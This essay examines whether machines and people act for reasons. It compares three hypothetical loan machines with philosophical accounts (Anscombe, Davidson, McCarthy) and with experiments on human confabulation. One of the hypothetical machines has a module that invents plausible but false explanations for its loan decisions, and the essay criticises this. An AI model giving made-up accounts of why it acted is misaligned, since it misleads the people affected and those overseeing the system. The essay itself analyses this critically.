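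### Three loan machines

Imagine three machines, much simpler than real lending software, that decide on loans for a bank. Each receives a form with the applicant's income and debt in thousands of pounds, along with details such as their job and address. Given the same form, all three always reach the same decision.

The silent machine subtracts twice the debt from the income and approves the loan if the result is at least 20. It prints only "yes" or "no".

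The table machine looks up its answer instead of doing this sum. It stores an answer for every pairing of a whole-number income from 0 to 200 with a whole-number debt from 0 to 100, 20,301 in all, and prints the one for the figures on the form. An engineer filled in the table by running the silent machine on each pair.

The explaining machine does the same sum as the silent machine, and then a separate module makes up a reason that customers are likely to accept. The module can read the form and the decision but not the sum.

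Maya earns 50 and owes 12, so her score is 26 and all three machines approve her loan. The explaining machine also prints that she has been in the same job for six years. If we raise her debt to 20 and change nothing else, her score falls to 10. The silent machine prints "no", and the table machine reads a different entry, which is also "no". The explaining machine rejects her loan too, and prints that she has moved house twice in three years. But she had moved just as often when it approved her loan, and her score doesn't depend on her job or her address.

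This test shows that all three decisions depend on Maya's debt and that the printed explanation is false. It doesn't distinguish the silent machine from the table machine, because both respond to the change in the same way. To distinguish them, we have to change something inside them. If the bank wants debt to count three times instead of twice, an engineer can change one number in the silent machine, and Maya's original application will then score 14 and fail. To get the same policy from the table machine, the engineer has to change 2,730 answers.

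### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh sets out three kinds of case in which the question, in this sense, does not apply.

In one case, the agent did not know what they were doing. Suppose you are spraying your lawn with what you think is weedkiller, and a neighbour asks why you are putting grass killer on it. If you are shocked to learn that it is grass killer, you were not intentionally putting grass killer on the lawn, though you were intentionally spraying it. So an action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

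The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep, or to cases where the answer gives only evidence or a cause. Someone who says "I'm going to be sick" and explains that they ate a bad oyster has given grounds for a prediction, not a reason for being sick.

Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question still applies when the answer is "for no particular reason", just as asking how much money someone has in their pocket still makes sense when the answer is "none". So a person can act intentionally without acting for a reason.

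Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. You can know what you are writing on a board without looking, though you would have to look to find out what someone else is writing. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. He can answer "Why?" at each step by giving the next one, but he need not run through the steps in his head. Anscombe thought it would be absurd to set out such reasoning in full every time, and said that she was describing an order in what people do, not a mental process.

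Anscombe was much stricter about hidden reasons. If someone sincerely says "I don't know why I did it", there may be an unknown cause, but she denied that there could be "a reason, if only he knew it", even if a psychoanalyst later persuades the person to accept some reason as theirs. Singh thinks she must also deny that people can be honestly mistaken about why they acted, since for her only the agent's own understanding of the action counts. That is hard to accept, because somebody may sincerely believe they criticised a colleague's work to help the colleague improve, while everybody else can see that they did it out of envy.

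The silent machine can't answer "Why?", but this alone does not settle whether it acts intentionally. Anscombe allowed that animals act intentionally, although a cat stalking a bird can't tell us what it is doing. But the cat keeps adjusting its movements to catch the bird, while nothing in the silent machine represents that it is refusing a loan, or what refusing loans is for. The bank knows both, so on Anscombe's view it seems we should ask the bank why. The same is true of the table machine.

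The explaining machine gives the wrong sort of answer. Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If the man's list includes butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective's list includes butter and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list. A person's knowledge of what they are doing is like the shopper's list because it guides the action, whereas the module's explanation is like a list made by a careless detective.

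### Davidson's causes

For Davidson, a person's reason for acting consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Like the woman with the umbrella, Larry may have had other reasons too, and Davidson held that the desire and belief that explain the visit are the ones that caused it. According to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a university guide to the paper in which he argued this, his main argument was that there is no real alternative to this view.

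Some opponents of Davidson think we can identify what an action was for by considering what the person would have done in other circumstances, without relying on mental causes. Suppose Mary thinks that asparagus is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted dull, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it because it was healthy. A researcher studying a machine may not need to decide whether Davidson or his opponents are right, because either way the test is to change one consideration and see whether the machine acts differently.

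A more serious difficulty is that the right desire and belief can cause a movement in the wrong way. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slips. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but he does not do it intentionally. Davidson's followers have tried to specify the right kind of causal link, and some require the desire to keep guiding the movement. The climber fails this test because his hand would have loosened in the same way even if the rope had been sticky and he had needed to do something else to drop the man. Anscombe replied, in a passage that Singh quotes, that whatever causal link anyone found, we could still ask whether the act was done for the sake of the end.

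Davidson also denied that people always know what they are doing intentionally. His example is a man who writes heavily on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to make ten legible copies. The man does not know whether the pressure reaches the bottom sheet. If it does, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally, even though he does not know it. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, calls this the most famous counterexample to Anscombe's view.

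Anscombe's defenders reply by distinguishing two cases. If the man can check the copies and press again, he may well know that he is making ten copies, just as someone halfway across a road knows that they are crossing it. If he has only one attempt and no idea whether it will work, his success may be too lucky to count as intentional. But a case from the philosopher John Schwenkler is harder to answer. A man is filling one of several cisterns and knows that some of them are broken, but not which. His happens to be sound. He has full control over what he is doing and is filling the cistern intentionally, but the most he can say is that he thinks he is filling it.

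Davidson and Anscombe may have been closer than these cases suggest. Hunter (2015) points out in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that Davidson thought an agent must know what they are doing under at least one description. The man with the carbon paper knows that he is writing and pressing hard. Anscombe accepted that people often fail to achieve what they ultimately want, and thought that error was rare only in the more immediate descriptions of what they do.

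The carbon paper example does not show that anyone can act for a reason they cannot state. The man is unsure only whether he is succeeding, and if we ask why he is pressing so hard, he can tell us at once that he wants ten copies. But Davidson's theory does allow for acting on a reason one cannot state. He thought that people usually know their reasons without needing evidence, but that they can be wrong about which motive made them act. If a reason is a cause, it can produce an action without the agent noticing it.

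On this theory, the silent machine looks more like an agent. The number it multiplies debt by and the pass mark of 20 together function partly as a desire to lend only to people who can repay, and the debt figure functions partly as a belief. Together they cause the refusal. The same is true of the explaining machine, which refuses Maya because of her debt, whatever the module prints.

Davidson would have disagreed. He thought that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and concluded that animals do not act intentionally. On his view, a loan machine would not either. But one can accept his account of reasons and causes without accepting this claim about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes scepticism about animal agency as "nowadays a moribund view".

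### People who cannot say why

The human case that philosophers discuss most comes from Mark Twain's novel *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling by raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up believing that slavery is right, and he decides that he ought to turn Jim in. He sets off in a canoe to do so, but when he meets two slave hunters he finds that he can't. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, and lets them think it is his father, ill with smallpox. Afterwards he feels guilty, because he believes he has done wrong.

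The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck deserves praise. According to Elizabeth Harman's *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007), Arpaly's central claim is that people are praiseworthy when they act in response to the features that actually make an action right. Huck does this, although he thinks he is acting wrongly. Driver, reviewing Arpaly's book in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), agrees that good people often have no clear view of what moves them. Another of Arpaly's examples is Oliver Single, a John le Carré character who decides, in a kind of mental haze, to side with the law against his own father.

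Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is as unaware as this. In blindsight, people with brain damage respond to objects they say they can't see. On Arpaly's account, as Holton reads it, Huck similarly acts for a moral reason with no idea that he is doing so. Holton thinks realistic examples of this are hard to find. When Twain read the episode to audiences in the 1890s, he planned to introduce it by saying that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". On Holton's reading, Huck is torn between his conscience and a feeling that he already half recognises as moral. A second critic, in *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?*, argues that Arpaly has mistaken an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles for an unknowing response to reasons.

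Whoever is right about the novel, Huck could presumably have told us that Jim was his friend, but he could not have explained why that should outweigh everything he had learned about slavery. Holton quotes Twain's memory of seeing, at the age of ten, a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him. The killing seemed to Twain "somehow wrong", but he could not have explained why. So a person can respond to a reason, and even state it, without being able to defend it, which is different from having a reason that one can't state at all.

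Experts may come closer to acting for a reason they cannot state. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, imagines someone who regularly picks winning horses but can't justify the choices. The bettor might be responding to how the horses walk before the race, which we could test by showing the bettor films of the same horse with its walk altered. If the bettor's choice changes, the walk affects it, just as Maya's debt affects the loan machines.

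The horse's walk might be only a cause of the bet, and not the bettor's reason for it. The colour of a jockey's shirt could also influence the choice, but nobody would call that a reason. Unlike the shirt, the walk is related to the horse's chance of winning. A skilled bettor would also probably stop responding to the walk if it stopped predicting winners, even if they never knew they had relied on it. If both are true, it seems reasonable to say that the bettor picked the horse for a reason they don't know. Anscombe would have to say that they bet on the horse because they thought it would win, and that the walk merely caused them to think so.

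People have long admired skill that does without stated reasons. In the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, a butcher called Ding reaches a kind of perfection in his work by no longer thinking about it. McCarthy's theory oddly implies that Ding would have less free will than a clumsy apprentice, just as an experienced driver would have less than a learner.

Moor argues more generally that people can make a decision without being aware of making it. We often choose food or clothes without knowing why. A driver can make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. Moor concludes that awareness is not essential to deciding, so its absence does not prevent a computer from making decisions.

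This seems right, but his examples are of different kinds. The driver who brakes because a van has pulled out is not attending to that reason, but could state it if asked at that moment. A shopper who buys one brand because of the colour of its packet could not tell us why, but the colour was probably never a reason. The horse bettor is the strongest of the three examples, because what moves them is both hidden from them and relevant to what they are trying to do.

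### Answers from a table

Philosophers and computer scientists use examples like the table machine to separate good behaviour from whatever normally produces it. McCarthy's example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). An ordinary program for the game considers its possible moves and what each would lead to. Because there are fewer than 20,000 ways of filling nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks, a programmer could instead store the best move for every position. The two programs would play identical games, but McCarthy attributes free will, in his simple sense, only to the one that considers its moves. He concludes that having free will depends on a system's structure and not just on its behaviour.

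McCarthy mentions that the computer scientist Ken Thompson built such programs for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. Before the game began, somebody, or some other program, had to compare the consequences of possible moves and work out the right ones to put in the table.

In 1981, the American philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a fixed time, such as an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. No one could build this machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, but if it existed, it could talk as sensibly as a person for an hour. Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies would be its programmers'.

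Block's machine would also give excellent reasons. If we asked why it had recommended one film over another, it would print a thoughtful answer that someone had stored for that question. It never compared the films, so that answer can't be why it recommended one of them. This is the opposite of the horse bettor, who has something like a reason but can't state it.

In one sense, the table machine refuses Maya because of her debt, since a smaller debt would have led it to a different answer. But a reason normally explains more than one decision. The rule that debt counts double explains why the silent machine refuses Maya, and also why it would refuse someone with the same income who owes 21. In the table machine, an engineer could change the answer for a debt of 20 without changing the answer for 21. No single feature of that machine works like a desire to avoid bad loans.

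Unlike the machine, a bank clerk who looked up answers in the same table would have a reason for relying on it. The clerk would refuse Maya because that was the answer in the table, and would use the table because doing so was part of the job. If the bank announced that the table was full of mistakes, the clerk would stop using it.

### A purpose that the program never had

Scott Alexander, an American blogger, describes a third kind of machine in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). A robot moves forward and scans its surroundings with a camera. Whenever the amount of blue in the image passes a threshold, it fires a laser at the blue area and moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that the robot is trying to rid the world of blue things.

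Alexander concludes from two tests that the robot was never trying to reduce the amount of blue. In one, a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, which has no effect, and it does the same every time it enters the room. In the other, someone puts a colour-reversing lens over the robot's camera. The robot does nothing to stop them, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. In his view, the robot carries out its program, and any purpose belonged to its programmers.

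He then supposes that the robot also has a side module with human-level intelligence. The module has no effect on the laser and can't see the program, so it learns about the robot only by watching what it does. It might well decide that the robot is on a quest to destroy everything blue. After someone fits the lens, it might be ashamed of the robot's failures and wonder why it had lost the will to go on.

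Shooting at a hologram does not by itself show that something has no goal, since a person who hated blue might do the same if they mistook the hologram for a solid object. But if we explained holograms to this person, they would shoot the projector instead. Explaining holograms to the module does not change what the robot shoots at, because the module's information has no effect on where the robot aims. If an engineer made the module's conclusions control the laser, the robot would shoot the projector, and the purpose that the module had wrongly inferred would become the robot's purpose.

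The same goes for the explaining machine. Its module generates the explanation that Maya was refused because she has moved house too often, which is false because the number of moves plays no part in the decision. The explanation would become true if the bank made the machine refuse people whenever its module could generate that reason. An agent's explanation of a past action can also shape what it does next time, as when somebody who has just claimed to be careful with money feels obliged to live up to the claim.

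A reader of Alexander's post, Wei Dai, suggested a robot that behaves exactly like the one in the post but works differently. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. It would still shoot at holograms, because it wrongly predicts that they will change colour, but it shoots in order to reduce the amount of blue, at least as its grid represents it. Like McCarthy's two programs for noughts and crosses, the two robots behave alike, and we have to look inside them to see that only one acts for the sake of a result.

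### Which of the loan machines acts freely?

McCarthy's account requires a system to compare the results of different actions. The silent loan machine weighs two facts about Maya, but it doesn't seem to compare the results of lending to her with those of refusing her.

But suppose the machine's designer tells us that the score minus 20 is the bank's expected profit on the loan, in hundreds of pounds, and that refusing earns nothing. The same calculation now seems to compare two outcomes and choose the better one. The designer's remark can't have given the machine free will, though. We would need some sign that the machine itself treats the number as a prediction, such as lowering its estimates when borrowers fail to repay.

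List would presumably say that the silent machine, like the thermostat, is not free, because one line of arithmetic explains it completely. If agency comes in degrees, the machine may have a tiny amount. List might change his verdict if the machine weighed thousands of considerations and adapted its plans to new circumstances, even if it remained silent.

Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about freedom as well as reasons, since Anscombe, as Hunter notes, was an incompatibilist and Davidson was not. On Anscombe's view, none of these machines acts freely if its behavior is determined, whatever we decide about its reasons. Davidson thought determinism doesn't rule out free action, so for him the main question is whether the right desires and beliefs produce the action. The table sets aside his view that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief.

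| Account | Silent machine | Table machine | Explaining machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | No reason of its own; not free | No reason of its own; not free | No reason of its own, whatever it prints; not free |
| Davidson | Something like a reason, the debt; could be free | Probably no reason, so not free | Something like a reason, but not the one it prints; could be free |
| McCarthy | Chooses for a reason, and freely, only if its score predicts results | Neither | As for the silent machine |
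| List | At most a trace of agency; not free | Not an agent; not free | As for the silent machine |

On all four accounts, the explaining machine does no better than the silent one, because the reasons it prints come from a part of the machine that has no influence on the decision.

### Must an agent be able to answer for what it does?

Some philosophers would reject this comparison because they think an agent must be able to answer for what it does, and neither machine can. The philosopher Ralf Stoecker argues that agency requires the ability to act on arguments, meaning considerations on which one might reasonably act. Aristotle reserved action in the full sense for mature human beings because he thought animals can't deliberate. Keshet's requirement that a responsible agent be able to commit itself to what it does is related to these views.

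The view that a system can act only for reasons it can state has some merit. When a person gives a reason, others can dispute it, and the person can then defend it or change their mind. If something could never take part in such an exchange, it is less clear what we add by saying that it had a reason and not just a cause. In a related point, Anscombe argues that there would be no such thing as intentional action if "for no particular reason" were the only answer anybody ever gave to the question "Why?".

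But this shows only that some agents must sometimes have answers, not that every agent must have one or be able to put it into words. Someone who can't speak after a stroke still reaches for a glass because they are thirsty. A cat hides behind a tree because it is hunting a bird. Infants act before they can explain anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers argue it would be hard to see how children develop human agency unless they began with a simpler kind.

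A natural reply is that people must answer for what they do if we are to hold them accountable, but that acting for a reason doesn't require this. McCarthy makes a similar distinction. His simple kind of free will doesn't require a system to know that it has choices or to be able to talk about them, but he says praise and blame need more structure.

The loan machines give this reply some support. Suppose Maya's debt was really 2, and somebody at the bank typed 20 by mistake. If she points this out and the bank corrects the form, the silent machine gives her a score of 46 and approves the loan. It can't discuss her objection, but the correction changes its decision in the right way. Now suppose she proves to the explaining machine that she has moved only once. The module apologises and cites another fault. It can do this indefinitely, and nothing she says to it will change the decision. If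 answering for a decision includes letting good objections change it, the silent machine is better at part of this than the explaining machine.

But the reply goes too far if it means that being able to discuss reasons adds nothing to agency. Suppose Maya's debt is a student loan that she has to repay only if her income rises. A human lender who heard this could decide that the debt should count for less. The silent machine can't take it into account, because neither the form nor the sum has a place for it. People who can discuss their reasons can learn about considerations that had never occurred to them. That makes them responsive to many more reasons, and on most compatibilist views it should make them freer too.

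How much we need an explanation also depends on whether we can check the decision another way. Moor says that if a bettor keeps picking winners, it hardly matters whether they can justify their choices, because we can judge them by their record. It matters much more when there is no clear standard of success. We can't easily count how many correct grades a professor has given, so we ask for the reasons behind them. Loans are somewhere in between. A bank can count how many borrowers fail to repay, but if it turns Maya away, it will never find out whether she would have repaid.

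Maya therefore has good grounds for demanding a reason, but she can demand it from the bank rather than the machine. Moor distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, which depends on having authority. The silent machine has power over Maya's loan only because the bank gave it that power. Someone at the bank can look at the machine's formula and tell her truthfully that her debt was too high for her income. She can then ask for the bank's reasons for counting debt twice.

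## How accurately do people report their own reasons?

The bank can check what its loan machine prints against the formula. Nobody can look up a formula for a person's decisions, so psychologists check people's explanations indirectly. They change one feature of a situation for some people and not for others, see whether the change affects what people do, and then ask them why they did it.

### Stockings, shocks and detergent

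In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by, in what looked like a consumer survey, which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they were "dealing with a madman".

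Nisbett and Wilson do not list the reasons the shoppers gave, but they mention knit, weave and sheerness as reasons that would seem plausible. They found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guess that shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen most of it.

In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill, which they believed would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. Shocks cause these symptoms too, so the researchers expected this group to blame the pill and tolerate stronger shocks. The group took four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to blame, but 3 of the 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical explanation for taking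 so much was that the person had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks.

When Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, described this experiment on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether the three people who noticed the influence could account for the whole difference between the groups. That seems unlikely, because if the other nine had taken no more current than usual, those three would have needed to take about 13 times the usual amount.

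In a third experiment, on word association, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

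People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86 percent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

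Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### Explaining by plausibility

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour using theories, shared with the people around them, about what normally causes such behaviour, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have worked out why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that none of their enemies had come.

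If this is right, outsiders who share the same theories should explain a person's judgements about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant had excellent academic results, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the application, predicted how such facts would affect them.

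The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation at all.

| What the readers judged | Match between readers' reports and the real effects | Match between readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers and the outsiders were both right about intelligence, since it is common knowledge that good academic results make a person seem clever. Both groups were wrong about the other three judgements, in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore say that an accurate report is evidence of privileged access (a way of knowing one's own mind that outsiders lack) only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

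This is a good standard, but the experiment is a fairly weak test of it. The experiment used only five facts, so each correlation rests on very few points. It also compares averages, which can hide a reader who knew something unusual about herself, such as that she always likes clumsy people.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do. They doubt that people can observe how one of these states leads to another.

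### Explaining a choice one did not make

Experiments on groups can't show which individuals are mistaken about their reasons. Some of the shoppers who took the right-most stockings would have taken them wherever they were placed. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden used a card trick to avoid this problem.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant why they had picked it. In three of these cases, the experimenter passed over the other face instead, using a copy hidden behind the chosen photograph.

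Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. The researchers then gave them several chances to say that something had been odd, and counted people who picked out the right photograph along with some wrong ones. The total was still no more than 26 percent. People noticed no more swaps when the two faces were very different, but somewhat more when they could take as long as they liked to choose.

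Most people who missed a swap then explained why they preferred a face they had rejected moments earlier. Some of their reasons could apply only to the new face. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might praise the dark hair of the woman now in front of them. This is confabulation, giving a false account of one's reasons while sincerely believing it. Other answers fitted the face they had actually chosen. One person, looking at a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many answers, such as liking the nose, could have applied to either face.

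Independent raters, who did not know which answers followed a swap, found those answers as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. A second study, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), used computer analysis to compare 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 ordinary ones and again found very few differences.

The swaps show that people can't tell when they are making up an explanation, and neither can their listeners. The 2005 paper raises the possibility that confabulation is normal and that we need an argument for thinking a report is truthful, but the evidence doesn't go that far. A false memory can sound just like a true one, and we don't conclude that all memories are false. The person who mentioned the smile seems to have remembered something real about the choice.

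The choices were also quick and unimportant, and nobody had warned the participants. The Lund researchers were certain, perhaps too certain, that most people would catch the swaps if they were looking for them. In a later thesis, Vogel found that people still miss false feedback about their choices when told to detect it. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action, so we seem to work out what we chose partly from what we did.

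### The shovel and the chicken shed

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied people whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech. Each half receives visual information from the opposite side of the point the person is looking at, and mainly controls the opposite hand. After the operation, a researcher can therefore show something to the right half without the information reaching the half that controls speech.

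In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager called P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The part of his answer about the chicken was true, but the part about the shovel was almost certainly false. The snow explains that choice, and the left half of his brain, which controls speech, had not seen the snow. Yet P.S. gave both explanations with no sign that one was a guess. Gazzaniga thought that the left half contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of the person's actions using whatever information it has.

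In this respect, P.S. was like the loan machine, whose explaining module had access to the decision but not the calculation behind it. Most people have not had this operation, so his case can't show how often people with intact brains explain their choices in the same way. It is better evidence that a sensible choice, such as matching a shovel with snow, can come with a false explanation.

### Reporting and inferring

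Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that psychologists had been asking people the wrong questions. They distinguished reporting what one is attending to, or has just attended to, from inferring why one did something. If we ask someone to multiply 17 by 6 aloud, they may say that ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, and the total is 102. They attended to each of these thoughts, so they can report them without a theory of how people do arithmetic. If we ask how they knew that seven sixes are 42, they can only say that it came to them, or guess.

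On this view, the researchers in the stocking study asked shoppers for information they had never had. The shoppers probably paid no attention to position, so they had no memory of it to report. They could not have worked out its effect either, because each saw only one arrangement. The researchers had to add up 52 choices to learn that position mattered.

But this does not justify all of the reports. People could have said they didn't know, but most gave a reason. We can use Ericsson and Simon's distinction between remembering and inferring to decide which reports to trust, but people do not usually say which parts of a report they remember and which they infer. In the face experiment, participants had also certainly attended to the face they chose.

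*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Position was only a cause of the shoppers' choices, like the umbrella's place beside the keys. Perhaps the last pair's position led a shopper to believe that its knit was finer, and they chose it for that reason. If so, "the knit is finer" would truly report their motivating reason, even though the belief was false and they didn't know what caused it.

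Other critics attacked the comparison with outsiders. In a passage that Johansson and colleagues quote, the psychologist Peter White called the original proposal "at present untestable", because we can't simply infer from the accuracy of people's reports whether they have access to their own thinking. A person might observe their own thinking and then misremember it, or know nothing about it and guess correctly. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They add that their studies don't rule out accurate reports, for instance from people who are trained and interrupted during a decision.

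Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried something similar with the Lund photographs. Each participant had three choices swapped. After one of these, the experimenter handed over the picture face down and began an interview. The interviewer led the participant back to the moment of choosing, asked what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling, and steered them away from general beliefs and justifications. After the interview, participants detected 80 percent of the swaps. Without it, results were similar to those in Sweden.

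This large improvement shows that people often still remember their choice even when they would normally fail to use that memory. But the interviewed participants had described their choice before they saw the wrong face, while the others had to explain it with the wrong face in front of them, and some of the improvement may come from this difference rather than from better introspection. Also, people who recognise that a picture is the wrong one remember which face they chose, but they may not know why they chose it.

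### How much do people think they know?

Before revealing the trick in the 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked the participants who had missed every swap whether they would notice one, and 84 percent said they would. This confidence could come from a general belief that one's own mind is easy to know, or from something narrower.

Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, found that students were more willing to accept that someone could be unaware of why he is deciding something than that he could be unaware of deciding it. They asked students to imagine that John is deciding to go outside and is paying close attention to his thoughts, but doesn't know why he is deciding this. Students tended to agree that this and similar cases could really happen, with an average of 5.34 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.09 for cases like one in which John doesn't know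 *that* he is deciding.

People were more confident about what usually happens when they make decisions. They tended to agree that if they pay attention, they can usually see what leads them to a decision (5.47), and agreed less that they can see what leads them to feel an urge (4.69). When Kozuch and Nichols described the pill and detergent experiments without revealing what the original participants had said, students expected those participants to know that they had blamed the pill (5.23), but not to know that "ocean" and "moon" had made them think of Tide (3.19). The original participants knew neither, so the students were wrong only about the pill.

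Kozuch and Nichols suspected that people expect to notice an influence when it looks like a reason. To test this, they described to some participants a game in which players gave more money to a stranger when there was a webcam on top of the computer. Others read about the same game with a drawing of an eye instead. Only the webcam gave players a sensible reason to be generous. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants leaned towards thinking that players would know about the webcam's effect (3.91) but not the drawing's (2.71).

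Kozuch and Nichols compare this overconfidence to people's belief that they understand zippers and flush toilets, which tends to weaken once they have to explain in detail how one works. We notice a few thoughts and intentions before a decision, just as we notice the parts of a zipper, and mistake this for understanding how they fit together. We also rarely find out that we were wrong. Their participants were mostly American students, and half of those in the pill and detergent study failed a test of whether they understood the description, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the contrast between decisions and other mental events appeared in several studies.

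### Is conscious will an illusion?

The American psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that the feeling of willing an action is an inference. We have this feeling when a thought comes just before an action, matches it, and seems to be its only likely cause. But unconscious processes might have produced both the thought and the action.

In an experiment by Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and another person moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. The other person secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there if they had heard the word "swan" through headphones a few seconds before the stop than if they had heard it half a minute before or just after.

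So people can feel that they willed something they did not. This doesn't show that their intentions never cause what they do. Balls do break windows, even though we also have to infer that one did and are sometimes wrong.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in a 2007 paper with the same title as Wegner's book, agrees that many of Wegner's arguments fail but thinks one can be improved. That argument starts from Carruthers's theory that we learn what we think by interpreting ourselves, much as we interpret other people. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) summarises this theory. The main difference is that we have extra evidence about ourselves, such as inner speech and mental images.

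Carruthers argues that our decisions are never conscious, although some of them seem to be. Suppose you say to yourself, "I'll take the train". He points out that a real decision settles what you will do, without further thought about whether to do it. But your silent sentence leads to action only if you take it as a sign that you have decided, and you want to carry out what you decide. All of this happens unconsciously, so he concludes that the sentence was not the decision.

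This argument is stronger than Wegner's because it doesn't depend on unusual cases in which people make mistakes. But it relies on a strict view of what a decision is. A signed contract also affects people only because they want to keep their agreements, but signing it still changes what they do. If saying "I'll take the train" kept you from driving, your conscious thought made a difference, whether or not we call it a decision.

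Even if Carruthers is right, we could still be free. His argument is a problem only for accounts of freedom that require a free choice to be a conscious event, which List's does not.

### Bad reports and partial freedom

People can act for a reason and still misreport it, so these experiments don't show that people have no reasons and invent them afterwards. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people also saw Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody, and everyone who saw this before the swinging cord credited the twirling. Like P.S.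 when he chose the shovel, they had responded intelligently to something useful but misreported what it was.

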